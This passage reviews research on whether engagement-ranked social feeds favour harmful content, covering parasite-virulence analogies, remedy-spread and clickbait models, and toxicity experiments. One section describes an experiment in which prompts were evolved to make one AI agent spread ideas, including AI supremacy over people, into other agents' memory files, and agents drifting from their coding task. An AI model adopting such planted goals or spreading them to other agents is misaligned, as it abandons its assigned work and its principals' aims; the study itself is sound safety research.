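Let p be the chance that a viewer reacts to an item, for instance by watching to the end, and let k be the number of further people to whom the software shows it after each reaction. Each view then leads, on average, to

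R = k × p

further views. Suppose that k is 30, that a mild video has p = 0.04 and that a harsher version has p = 0.05. R is 1.2 for the mild video and 1.5 for the harsh one. If each starts with 100 views, the tenth round after that brings the mild video about 620 views and the harsh one about 5,800. (The numbers are invented, and real feeds use many more signals.)

Now suppose that the harsh video upsets one viewer in ten so much that they never open the app again. Its R is still 1.5, because the software has already counted their reactions. The formula for R, unlike the one for R₀, has no term for the loss of a host. Harm can slow the item's spread only through p, or through reactions that count against it, such as a mute or a report. The video might lose a few future viewers as the pool of users shrinks, but it lasts only for days, so it loses very little when someone who might have used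 the app for years leaves.

A format lasts longer than an item, so it can lose more views by driving users away, but the other formats lose views too. Suppose that a harsh version of some format gets 20% more views than the mild version and drives away 5% of all users within a year. The harsh version then gets 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14 times the views that the mild version had at the start. The mild version falls to 0.95 times its starting views, although it drove nobody away. The harsh version still gets 20% more views than the mild one, so creators who compare the two have as much reason as before to copy it.

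This changes if the two versions have separate audiences, because viewers driven away by the harsh version then reduce only its own audience. Even so, the harsh version would fall behind only if more than a sixth of its audience left. The company that runs the platform has a reason to step in because it loses all of a departing user's views, while any single format loses only some of them.

How far the theory applies depends on the platform. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, distinguishes feeds that rely mostly on personal connections, such as Facebook's and LinkedIn's, from TikTok and Instagram Reels, which largely match items to users' interests. When an item depends on friends to pass it on, those who are embarrassed by it or have stopped posting can slow its spread. Acerbi cites a study of the BBC's website in which stories about accidents and disasters were the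 most read, while people mostly shared stories about social welfare, science and technology. Sharing affects a person's reputation in a way that private reading doesn't. A feed that ranks by viewing time may therefore remove a check that sharing used to provide, though the BBC study wasn't designed to test this.

### Design, choice and the cost of spreading

Acerbi also makes what is probably the strongest case against treating content as a parasite. People post for their own reasons, such as looking competent or showing loyalty to a group, and the spread of an item is often a by-product. They also deliberately change what they copy. So to explain what succeeds, we should look at what producers are trying to achieve.

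Selection can still operate when changes are deliberate, because people often can't predict which of their ideas will work. In an experiment with AI agents, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026, *Mind Viruses*) looked for prompts that would make one agent spread an idea to others. They couldn't tell in advance what would be contagious, so they had a language model rewrite a pool of prompts, measured how well each version spread and repeated the process with the best ones. Every change was purposeful, but much of the gain in contagiousness still came from selection. A creator who tries five headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing something similar. Unlike parasites, though, creators can also foresee a result and go straight to it, or decide that they don't want it. So content may evolve much faster than parasites do, and its direction depends more on what creators want.

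A related worry is that content has no stable lines of descent. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic and colleagues traced text memes that Facebook users copied by hand between 2009 and 2011. According to Acerbi, one message about health care appeared word for word more than 470,000 times, but on average 11 copies in 100 differed from the original. At that rate, if changes are independent, about 31% of messages would be intact after ten rounds of copying. Some changes reversed the meaning. One version of the health-care message opposed taxes, and another was about beer.

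Harm can still evolve when the wording changes, as long as copies resemble the original in how harmful they are. Suppose the posts that creators imitate score 10 points above average on a 100-point toxicity scale. If imitations keep half of that difference, the next batch will average 5 points higher than the last. If they keep none of it, toxicity won't rise, however strongly the feed rewards it. Breeders use the same arithmetic to predict milk yield. The argument therefore depends on how much of a post's hostility its imitations keep, which the Facebook figures don't show because they measure changes in wording.

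Critics also complain that the language of infection makes people sound gullible. Quillette's *Why Mind Viruses Are Real* (2024), which defends the comparison, summarises their objection that such language portrays people as helpless victims of whatever they come across and can demonise those who hold unpopular beliefs. This is a fair criticism of how people use the metaphor, but selection doesn't require gullible viewers. Someone can choose each video sensibly and still regret spending the evening watching them. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* makes a more damaging objection, that a theory can't be used to predict how virulent an idea will be if it ignores why people choose to spread it. The formula above has this problem, since p could rise or fall with harm.

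The biggest gap in the analogy is that the trade-off hypothesis ties a parasite's spread to the damage it does, but a post can spread without damaging anyone. A video of a dog on a skateboard can reach millions of people and leave nearly all of them slightly happier. Even if a feed lacks the constraint that limits virulence in parasites, selection for engagement will increase harm only if the features that win reactions also tend to do harm.

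The agent experiment even suggests that being harmful can hinder an idea's spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread. They counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea. Two of the ideas were mostly benign, such as a devotion to whales, and two were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. The harmful ideas generally spread less well, and three of the six models compared did not adopt AI supremacy at all. A short warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all spread.

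Developers train such models to refuse harmful goals, but nobody trains social-media users that way. The experiment also counted an idea as harmful if it harmed people, not the agents that took it up. Even the whale idea took time from the agents, which discussed whales and planned a project to preserve their sounds when they were supposed to be writing software. The parallel with parasites is closest when it comes to time. If a feed rewards viewing time, an item can succeed only by taking some of its users' time, as a parasite takes resources from its host, though losing that time harms users only if they regret it.

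### Which predictions survive

The prediction that content will settle at a moderate level of harm doesn't carry over, at least for single items, because it depends on the loss of hosts. Neither does the hope that content will become mild on its own. Flegr's claim about short lives also applies only weakly, because harming users benefits a single item hardly any more on a platform where they come and go quickly than on one where they stay for years.

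The biology of new epidemics may be a more useful comparison. Early in an epidemic, the strain that spreads fastest does best. An item in a feed never gets past that stage, because feeds discard stale posts before lasting value can make up for a slow start. This favours items that get a quick reaction. Whether it makes content more harmful depends on whether harmful items are the ones that get quick reactions.

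The timing of harm should also matter. A user who taps "not interested" is the closest equivalent in a feed to a patient who feels ill and stays at home. Those taps can limit the spread of an item that annoys people at once, but not of one that leaves them with a false belief they never discover. Among items that get the same number of clicks and replies, those whose harm appears late or goes unnoticed should therefore spread further than those that people dislike immediately.

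Finally, creators should be more careful with their audiences when their income depends on keeping the same people. Acerbi expects creators who live on subscriptions to be more sensitive to the norms of a particular audience than those who need broad reach. One way to test this would be to follow creators who switch from advertising to subscriptions and see whether their later work does less harm, by a measure chosen beforehand. Comparing newsletters with short videos wouldn't be a fair test, because they attract different creators and audiences.

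## What do models of cultural evolution and of content markets predict?

A creator who lives on subscriptions loses money by disappointing people, but some practices spread because they don't work. Someone who rubs a useless ointment on a bad knee will still have a bad knee next month and keep using the ointment, so friends will keep seeing it. If a week of exercises had cured the knee, friends would have seen the exercises much less. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) modeled this effect mathematically in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*.

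### How a useless remedy can outcompete a cure

The model follows someone who falls ill and tries a remedy. In its simplest version, they display the remedy to other sick people until they recover, give up on it or die. Observers copy it at a constant rate, whether or not it works. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that outsiders can rarely tell whether the patient has the same illness as they do, or would have recovered anyway. The remedy's cultural fitness W is the conversion rate times the average time on display:

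W = c × 1/(r + a + d)

- c is the number of converts per year of display.
- r is the rate of recovery with the remedy.
- a is the rate at which patients abandon the remedy.
- d is the death rate.

A good remedy raises r, which shortens the display. But it also lowers a, because patients who recover slowly become dissatisfied and try something else. In the model, a falls exponentially as r rises: a = A × e^(−kr), where A is the abandonment rate for a remedy that prevents recovery and k measures how strongly abandonment falls as recovery gets faster.

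The table uses values consistent with the paper's. A patient converts one person per month of displaying a remedy, and the illness lasts two months without treatment (r = 6 per year). Patients give up a remedy after about 0.3 months if it prevents recovery (A = 40) and after about six months if it is useless (k = 0.5). Deaths are rare enough to make almost no difference.

| Effect on speed of recovery | r (per year) | a (per year) | Average time on display | Converts per user |
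|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | 0 | 40 | 0.3 months | 0.3 |
| Halves it | 3 | 8.9 | 1.0 months | 1.0 |
| None | 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 months | 1.5 |
| Doubles it | 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 months | 1.0 |
| Quadruples it | 24 | almost 0 | 0.5 months | 0.5 |

The useless remedy spreads, while the one that doubles the speed of recovery slowly dies out because each of its users converts slightly less than one other person on average.

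Fitness peaks where r = ln(kA)/k, which is 6.0 here. This happens to equal the natural rate of recovery, so the fittest remedy has no effect. A harmful remedy is fittest if the peak lies below the natural rate, as it does when abandonment is low enough relative to recovery. If patients are slower to give up on a remedy and A is 10, the peak moves to r = 3.2, and the fittest remedy nearly doubles the length of the illness. It gains 2.3 converts per user, compared with 1.8 for a useless remedy and 1.0 for the cure that doubles the speed of recovery. Tanaka and colleagues expect patients to persist in this way where social norms favour traditional remedies or where a treatment is hard to learn.

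Like the trade-off hypothesis for parasites, this model has an intermediate optimum. However, damage to a host shortens the time a parasite has to spread, whereas patients harmed by a remedy display it for longer, unless they give it up.

The result changes if people keep displaying a remedy after they recover. Suppose each recovered user wins one convert a year. With A back at 40, the cure that doubles the speed of recovery gains about 9.6 converts per user and the useless remedy 1.9, because people stick with the cure for years. Illnesses that keep coming back also favour good remedies, since a satisfied patient displays the remedy again each time. If observers preferred to copy what works, only good remedies would spread.

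Poor remedies are common. Tanaka and colleagues report that Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because they were unsafe or ineffective. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that long display is why poor remedies are common. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* offers a rival explanation, that people hear unrepresentative reports about treatments. It also calls poor treatments an anomaly, because what people learn from others is generally reliable in other areas of life. So the model may explain an exception, and treating it as a rule for all culture would be risky.

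The closest equivalent in a feed is probably advice. A viewer whose insomnia ends no longer needs videos about it, while one who still can't sleep keeps watching and may post about each new trick. That would favour bad advice. But a video also stays online after its maker recovers, which resembles the version of the model that favours cures. Which effect is larger depends on how long feeds keep showing old videos, and most drop them quickly.

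### An idea whose harm never slows it down

The patients in Tanaka and colleagues' model react when a remedy fails, but Mehta and Rosenberg (2020), in *Modelling anti-vaccine sentiment as a cultural pathogen*, study an idea that gets no such feedback. They define a cultural pathogen as a culturally transmitted trait that worsens some particular aspect of its bearer's health, whatever its other effects.

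In their model, an infectious disease and anti-vaccine sentiment spread at the same time. Undecided people either catch the sentiment from those who already have it or decide in favour of vaccination on their own. Anti-vaccine people can also change their minds. Anyone who comes to favour vaccination stays in favour, and only these people get vaccinated.

Let c now be the rate at which the sentiment spreads, s the rate at which anti-vaccine people change their minds and b the rate at which newcomers replace people who die. In a wholly undecided population, each anti-vaccine person converts c/(s + b) others. The sentiment persists if this number exceeds 1 + w/b, where w is the rate at which undecided people choose vaccination for themselves. Quick decisions raise this threshold, so they protect people from the sentiment much as a vaccine protects them from a disease. With a 50-year lifespan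 (b = 0.02) and ten years on average to decide (w = 0.1), each anti-vaccine person would have to convert more than six others for the sentiment to persist.

Even a minority view can keep the disease circulating. If each case would infect four people in a fully susceptible population, the disease dies out once fewer than a quarter of people are susceptible. If the sentiment keeps 30% susceptible, each case leads to 1.2 more and the disease persists. Mehta and Rosenberg also find that the disease can return suddenly after a long absence.

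When people mix mainly with others who share their view, the disease spreads more easily, but the sentiment spreads less because the people who hold it meet fewer undecided people. A feed that groups users by opinion changes whose views they read but not whom they meet in person, so it could slow the spread of the sentiment without making the disease spread more easily.

The harm in this model comes from the assumption that only the anti-vaccine view is contagious. Mehta and Rosenberg cite evidence that it behaves more like a contagion than the pro-vaccine view does, but they also leave out any effect of the disease on opinion, so a measles outbreak in the model doesn't change anyone's mind about vaccines.

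### What people retell and what they share

Neither model explains why a harmful idea would be more attractive than a harmless one. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) tested negative, threatening and disgusting content, each of which earlier experiments had found to have an advantage. It used short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In the disgust story, for example, a hospital outbreak spread either through faeces in the toilets or by touch.

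In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain formed chains of three. The first person read a story and rewrote it as if telling a friend, and each later person did the same with the previous person's version. More information survived from negative and threatening versions of the stories than from neutral ones, but disgust made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, 1,200 people read the same stories and said whether they would share them. The negative detail raised the odds of sharing by about 90% on a large anonymous network and about 80% among friends. Threat had no significant effect. Disgust lowered the odds by about 30% on the anonymous network and had no significant effect among friends.

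So negative content did well in both retelling and sharing, and disgust did well in neither. But there was only one story of each kind. No story had a positive version, so emotional content in general might have the same advantage. The study also measured only what participants said they would share. The result for threat does not fit well with Acerbi's later idea that people share threatening stories to look alert or competent.

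The changed detail gave a story an advantage in two of the three comparisons for retelling, but in only two of the six for sharing. Acerbi suggests that content may matter less when people don't have to remember it. If that's right, online sharing could select for content less strongly than word of mouth does.

In *Digital Culture* (2023), Acerbi recommends starting from scepticism about gloomy accounts of online influence. Estimates put misinformation at between 0.15% and 5% of the information that circulates on social media. People often engage with false stories because they find them funny, or to say that they are false. In experiments, people tend to make too little use of what they could learn from others, which suggests that they are more stubborn than gullible. These are good reasons not to infer harm from share counts. The low overall percentage is less reassuring, since a few people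 may see a great deal of misinformation. Acerbi also cites a study in which the spread of rumours on Twitter fitted indiscriminate copying better than the preferences the researchers tested. This gives some support to the way Tanaka and colleagues model copying.

### When creators compete for a place in the ranking

Ranking software doesn't appear in any of these models. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, include it, along with creators who know what it rewards. Each creator chooses how much quality q to put into a post and how many tricks g, such as clickbait or offensive wording. In their simplest example:

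- The post's engagement is q + g.
- It costs the creator q + γg, where γ is less than 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality.
- Its benefit to a reader is α + q − g/t, where α is the value of a post made with no effort and t is the reader's tolerance for tricks.

The platform shows each reader the most engaging post among those with a benefit of at least zero, and the creator of that post earns 1. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can gain by changing strategy.

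The first case has two creators, α = 1, t = 1, and tricks that take no effort to add. Creators then add tricks until the reader is barely willing to read, which happens at g = 1 + q. Readers tolerate more tricks in better posts, so the best posts also have the most clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. Posts whose authors seemed angrier had more likes, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because readers may have liked the anger.

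More surprisingly, average quality can fall when tricks take more effort. If tricks take no effort, a creator who exerts 0.5 units of effort puts it all into quality. If each unit of tricks takes 0.2 units of effort, competition still forces the creator to use them, and the same 0.5 produces a quality of only 0.25 along with 1.25 units of tricks. Averaged across the whole equilibrium, the quality of what people read falls from about 0.67 to 0.39. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula might improve quality, since creators would no longer have to put effort into working out how to game it.

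This doesn't mean that readers would benefit. In the example with free tricks, their average benefit is zero, because the tricks cancel out everything that quality adds. When tricks cost 0.2, it is about 0.01, since a few of the posts made with the least effort contain fewer tricks than readers would put up with. Readers are very slightly better off with lower quality. They would do far better if the platform chose posts at random, because nobody would then have a reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and each post would have a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation is better for readers than engagement ranking whenever readers are all alike and effortless posts have some value to them. With two types of reader, either method can be better in a related version of the model.

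Ranking by engagement can even produce less total engagement than ranking by quality would. This can happen when readers differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, because each creator then aims at a small group and invests little in quality. In practice, however, quality is hard to measure.

In this model, the score counts tricks and quality equally, and the damage comes from assuming that raising it with tricks takes less effort. The model also limits the damage by assuming that readers know a post's benefit in advance and refuse it if it would leave them worse off. Readers can therefore miss out on something better, but they never suffer a loss. The model doesn't cover a false health claim that readers believe, or a video that they regret the next morning.

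*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) relaxes the second assumption by varying how well audiences can tell good content from bad. When audiences can't tell them apart well enough, content generally collapses to low quality. Good and bad content can coexist stably only under particular combinations of how much attention audiences have and how strongly providers respond to incentives.

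### When users' reactions steer the ranking

A feed can get worse without creators changing anything. In the model in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), the stock of news items is fixed and unbiased, and the feed gets worse because of which users react.

The news concerns a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' views and the claims in news items both follow a bell curve around the truth. A user sees which side an item is on and decides whether to click. Most users prefer their own side, and all of them click more on items near the top. After reading, a user may like or share the item if its claim is close to their own view. The ranking gives each click 1 point and each like or share η extra points. Among equally common kinds of item, clicks are then roughly proportional to

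1 + η × h

where h is the rate at which an item attracts likes and shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accurate item has h = 0.05 and an extreme one has h = 0.25. If η is 0, they score the same. If η is 100, the accurate item scores 6 and the extreme one 26. In Germano and colleagues' simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items that users clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so the platform would choose a high η. The researchers suggest taxing likes and shares to give the platform a reason to choose a lower one.

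These results depend on users with extreme views being the most inclined to like and share content. When Germano and colleagues made all users equally inclined to do so, a higher η still raised engagement but reduced both misinformation and polarization, because moderates are the majority and items near the truth then collect the most likes.

The assumption is reasonable for politics. Germano and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million American Facebook users, which found that the political news people shared was concentrated at the two ideological extremes, while sport and entertainment showed no such pattern. They also looked at Italian and American surveys from before and after Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. After the change, people who used the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely than non-users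 to hold extreme positions and dislike their opponents. This fits the model, but something else in those years may have affected internet users differently from non-users.

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, assume instead that users are more likely to stop and read a negative post than a neutral or positive one. They simulated French political Twitter using data from autumn 2021, including how often people posted, whose posts they shared and how negative their own posts were. In three versions of the simulation, software learned to rank posts by how likely a user was to share them. A fourth version showed the newest posts first.

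The version that ranked by tone alone showed users on average 26% more negative content than the chronological one. Chavalarias and colleagues emphasise that the excess was over 300% for some users, but extreme cases were about as common without ranking. In the chronological version, 3.1% of users saw more than 3.5 times as much negativity as the accounts they followed produced, compared with 2.6% to 3.6% in the ranked versions. The average is therefore better evidence of ranking's effect.

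The team also ran the simulation on an artificial network of 25,000 users. After two months, accounts that posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most popular 1% as in the whole population. These accounts did less well in the chronological version, but they still had an advantage because users preferred to read them.

Chavalarias and colleagues write that engagement ranking "necessarily" overexposes users to negative content, but this holds only if users are biased towards negative posts. Any such bias, however weak, produced the overexposure, and its strength hardly affected the amount. Negative posts also aren't necessarily harmful, since they include flood warnings and most of the accurate reporting on a war.

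These models also treat the platform's structure as given. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compares chronological and popularity ranking on simulated versions of Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, each with the same kinds of users and content. In the simulations, the platform's structure determined whether ranking could affect the quality of what spread.

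### More harm, less harm or something in between

| Model | What produces the harm | What limits or reverses it | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | Patients keep using remedies that fail | Display after recovery, relapses, copying what works | Intermediate, or none if cures win |
| Mehta and Rosenberg | Only the anti-vaccine view is contagious | Undecided people quickly choose vaccination | Persistent, or none if the sentiment dies out |
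| Immorlica and colleagues | Tricks raise engagement more cheaply than quality | Readers refuse posts that would leave them worse off | Tricks up to the limit of readers' tolerance |
| Germano and colleagues | Users with extreme views like and share the most | Moderates react as often, or likes and shares count for little | More as η rises, or less if everyone is equally keen |
| Chavalarias and colleagues | Users stop more often at negative posts | Users have no such bias | More than in a chronological feed |

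Harm settles at an intermediate level in the models where people can reject what fails them, as when patients drop a remedy or readers skip a post with too many tricks. Such rejection can limit harm in a feed even if nobody leaves the platform, but, like a tap on "not interested", it works only against harm that people notice in time. The models of Germano and colleagues and of Chavalarias and colleagues don't include it. Creators in these models never change what they make, so harm can rise only as far as the existing items allow. The results therefore concern amplification and can't show whether the supply becomes more harmful.

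The models also make competing predictions that researchers could test. If Germano and colleagues are right about the mechanism, giving more weight to likes and shares should make political news less accurate but have little effect on sports news. If the cause is a general preference for negative posts, sports news should become more negative too. If low-effort tricks are the cause, what creators write should change, including the posts people see in a chronological feed.

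## Does harmful content win more engagement?

Harmful content does well in these models because of an assumption about how people react. The most direct test of that assumption is a field experiment that removed toxic posts from people's feeds.

### Hiding toxic posts

In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*) recruited 742 people in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension on their computers. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what participants saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, about half of the participants, chosen at random, also had toxic posts and comments hidden from them. The team counted text as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.3, the level at which about three in ten people would call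 it rude. Other posts moved up to fill the gaps, usually within half a second, so users had little chance to notice.

The extension hid about 7% of the content the three platforms offered and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the average. "Possible" marks results that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
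|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9% | no clear change | −7% |
| Advertisements seen | −27% | possible fall of 6% | no data |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | no data |
| Likes, posts and reposts | possible fall of 10% | no clear change | possible rise |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, although the extension hid only 5% of the content. Toxic content on Facebook therefore seems to hold a disproportionate share of users' attention. The effects on engagement were larger for people who, in the first two weeks, had seen more toxic content than the median user.

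Participants made up for most of the time lost on the three platforms by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites that the team tracked, mainly social media such as Reddit. The fall in their own toxicity suggests that hostility spreads between users. They may have copied the tone around them, or had fewer insults to answer.

One objection is that removing any 7% of a ranked feed might make it duller, because platforms have already chosen the items for engagement. The main experiment can't rule this out, since the extension hid nothing from the comparison group. The team replies that the mix of topics hardly changed, and that in an earlier Facebook experiment people who saw less from like-minded sources spent just as much time there. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which one group had random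 posts hidden, but it wasn't designed to measure engagement. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. Under another standard method of calculating uncertainty, the combined fall in engagement across the three platforms is only borderline significant, although the result for Facebook holds.

Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, seem to contradict these findings (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). In the stronger trial, which had 100,000 users, the company hid posts and comments with a toxicity score of at least 0.7. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but visits, posts viewed, advertisements seen and posts written did not detectably change. Neither did the number of offensive posts that users wrote.

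But there was very little offensive content to hide. In the comparison group, it appeared in only about one post view in 1,700 and one comment view in 400. Even if an offensive post were ten times as engaging as an ordinary one, these posts would account for only about 0.6% of engagement with posts, too little for the trial to detect. The Nextdoor result is good evidence that a fairly polite platform can hide its worst posts while losing almost no engagement, but weak evidence about the much larger number of posts that three readers in ten would call rude.

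### Why people click on what they dislike

People might spend time on toxic posts because they enjoy them, or because they can't resist looking. To find out which, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults, who transcribed social-media posts as practice for a longer paid task. For the second post, some people saw a declaration of hatred for Black people, and others saw the same sentence about Mondays. A third group saw an obscene insult, and a fourth saw a polite version of that insult. Everyone could click to read three comments below the post, though doing so earned them nothing.

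On average, 34% of people clicked. The toxic versions raised this share by 6 percentage points. The increase was 9 points for the hateful post and 3 for the insult, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for transcribing 100 similar posts. Those who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more than those who had read about Mondays, against an average of about $13.60. They also rated the posts less entertaining, at 24 out of 100 compared with 35. The insult made no difference to the payment people asked for, and those who saw it found the posts slightly more entertaining than those who saw the polite version.

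So the post that people disliked most also gained the most clicks. This is suggestive, but the team tested only one post of each kind, and the difference in payment was no longer significant without the participants from a pilot study. The classifier also scored the insult as more toxic (0.98) than the hateful post (0.80), while the payments suggest that the hateful post was more harmful.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) uses an economic model to explain how harm and engagement can rise together. A user may wish a nasty post weren't there but still stay to read the replies or argue. The post makes the visit worse but also longer, and a platform that sells advertising can profit from the extra time.

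Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes something similar in politics. Engagement with sport or fashion tends to reflect interest, but many comments on Kamala Harris's X account appear to come from her opponents, who would probably prefer not to follow her.

Toxic posts may also benefit their readers. In the 2026 experiment, people whose extension hid toxic posts reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the comparison groups, possibly because they felt lonelier. The link between toxicity and engagement is therefore only indirect evidence of a link between harm and engagement.

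### Clicks, likes and shares favour different content

The news site Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story, showing each to a random group of readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests, which date from 2013 to 2015 according to PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*. Negative words raised clicks and positive words lowered them. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised clicks by 2.3%, according to the abstract on the University of Giessen's *Featured Research* page. Readers clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so a 2.3% gain means three or four more clicks for every 10,000 showings.

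That is a small effect, though it could add up over many headlines, and a negative headline isn't necessarily a harmful one.

On Facebook, negative news appears to get less engagement than other news. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) examined about 6 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions, such as likes, and 13% fewer comments, with no significant overall difference in shares.

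Both findings can be right. Upworthy's readers clicked in private, whereas friends can see a like on Facebook, and liking the news of a fatal crash may look callous. Similarly, in the toxicity experiment, hiding toxic posts clearly reduced how often people opened comment sections but had little effect on their public reactions. Talaga and colleagues also compared different stories and could not tell how many people Facebook had shown each post to, so Upworthy's tests are better evidence of the effect of wording.

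Public reactions also differ from one another. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained language models to predict a post's likes and shares from its text on X and two smaller rivals, Bluesky and Mastodon, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. Posts that told personal stories or expressed warmth tended to get more likes on all three platforms.

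Shares followed a different pattern on each platform. Among X posts without links, insults and attacks on people's identity were associated with more predicted shares, while respect, nuance and personal stories were associated with fewer. Bluesky users tended to repost neutral, unemotional posts. Mastodon users tended to share posts that showed reasoning and compassion, though insults were also associated with slightly more shares. On X, a post's toxicity was only weakly related to how many people saw it. These correlations are weak (at most 0.12 for toxicity and shares on X) and may partly reflect topic, but they suggest that a warm post on X can get more likes but fewer shares.

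Ranking can benefit harmless content in much the same way as toxic content. Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. The change had similar effects on toxic posts and on "good morning" greetings, a popular genre on the app, both in the number viewed and in how often people shared the ones they saw. So the ranking had been selecting greetings for many users, much as it selected hateful posts for others.

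None of these studies measures how long people watch individual videos, which matters a great deal on TikTok.

### Does engagement keep rising as content gets worse?

In a 2018 note, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described how engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what the company allows. According to Packt Hub, Facebook's research found that wherever the company sets that limit, people engage more on average with content close to it, even though they don't like the content.

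This could mean that engagement keeps rising as content gets more harmful, so the most harmful content still allowed gets the most engagement. A stricter rule would then remove the most engaging posts and leave milder ones at the top. But it could also mean that people are drawn to content because it is nearly forbidden, in which case a stricter rule would make milder posts more attractive. Zuckerberg's statement fits both explanations, and it is a company's summary of its own averages, which may hide large differences between, say, nudity and insults.

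Törnberg found that predicted likes on X rose with toxicity up to a score of about 0.14 and then fell. On Bluesky, they peaked at about 0.31. On Mastodon, the most toxic tenth of posts did best, but highly toxic posts are rare there, so that result may come from a few unusual cases.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Zuckerberg was describing how people react before Facebook reduces the reach of borderline posts. Törnberg's data come from platforms after any ranking and moderation, so the downturn may partly reflect what X does to abusive posts. Likes may also start to fall at a lower level of toxicity than clicks do, because a like looks like an endorsement. In the toxicity experiment, posts scoring above 0.3 still increased the time people spent on Facebook and how often they opened comment sections. That experiment used a different classifier, so its scores don't match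 Törnberg's exactly. It also tested only one threshold, so it can't show where clicks or time spent start to fall as toxicity rises.

Likes probably peak at mild rudeness, while private engagement keeps rising as content gets ruder, even when many people find it offensive. Whether private engagement eventually falls is unknown. Most of this evidence concerns rude or negative wording, so even the direction of the relationship could be different for false claims or for videos that people regret watching.

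If the curves differ in this way, the level of harm that selection favours depends on the weights in the ranking formula. Suppose that four versions of a post differ only in their hostility, and that a like counts for 1 point. The last three columns show each version's score when opening the comments counts for 1, 10 or 20 points. (The numbers are invented.)

| Version | Chance of a like | Chance of opening comments | Score (1 point) | Score (10 points) | Score (20 points) |
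|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mildly rude | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hostile | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Abusive | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The mildly rude version wins with the first set of weights, the hostile one with the second and the abusive one with the third, although readers behave the same way each time.

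How creators respond also depends on which metrics they watch. On X, the 1% of posts with the highest predicted total of likes and shares had a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all scored posts, so creators who imitate the tone of these top posts should become milder. However, those who care mainly about shares may learn to be more insulting.

The effect of rudeness on engagement also depends on how rude the writing already is. Törnberg had a language model rewrite nine neutral statements in eight styles, such as angry, personal and informational, and then picked the versions with the highest predicted engagement. Versions that could stray further from the original gained four to six times as much predicted engagement as those that had to stay close to it. They were also more personal and, especially on X and Bluesky, less civil. This tested the prediction models and involved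 no human readers, but it is consistent with engagement rising with rudeness up to a point and then falling, so that a very formal writer can gain by being a little rude but an abusive one would get more likes by toning it down.

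## Does engagement ranking show people more harmful content?

Hostile posts get more of some kinds of engagement. To test whether they appear in more feeds as a result, researchers have compared ranked feeds with unranked ones.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected such pairs on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 Americans through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, covering the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. The team also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order.

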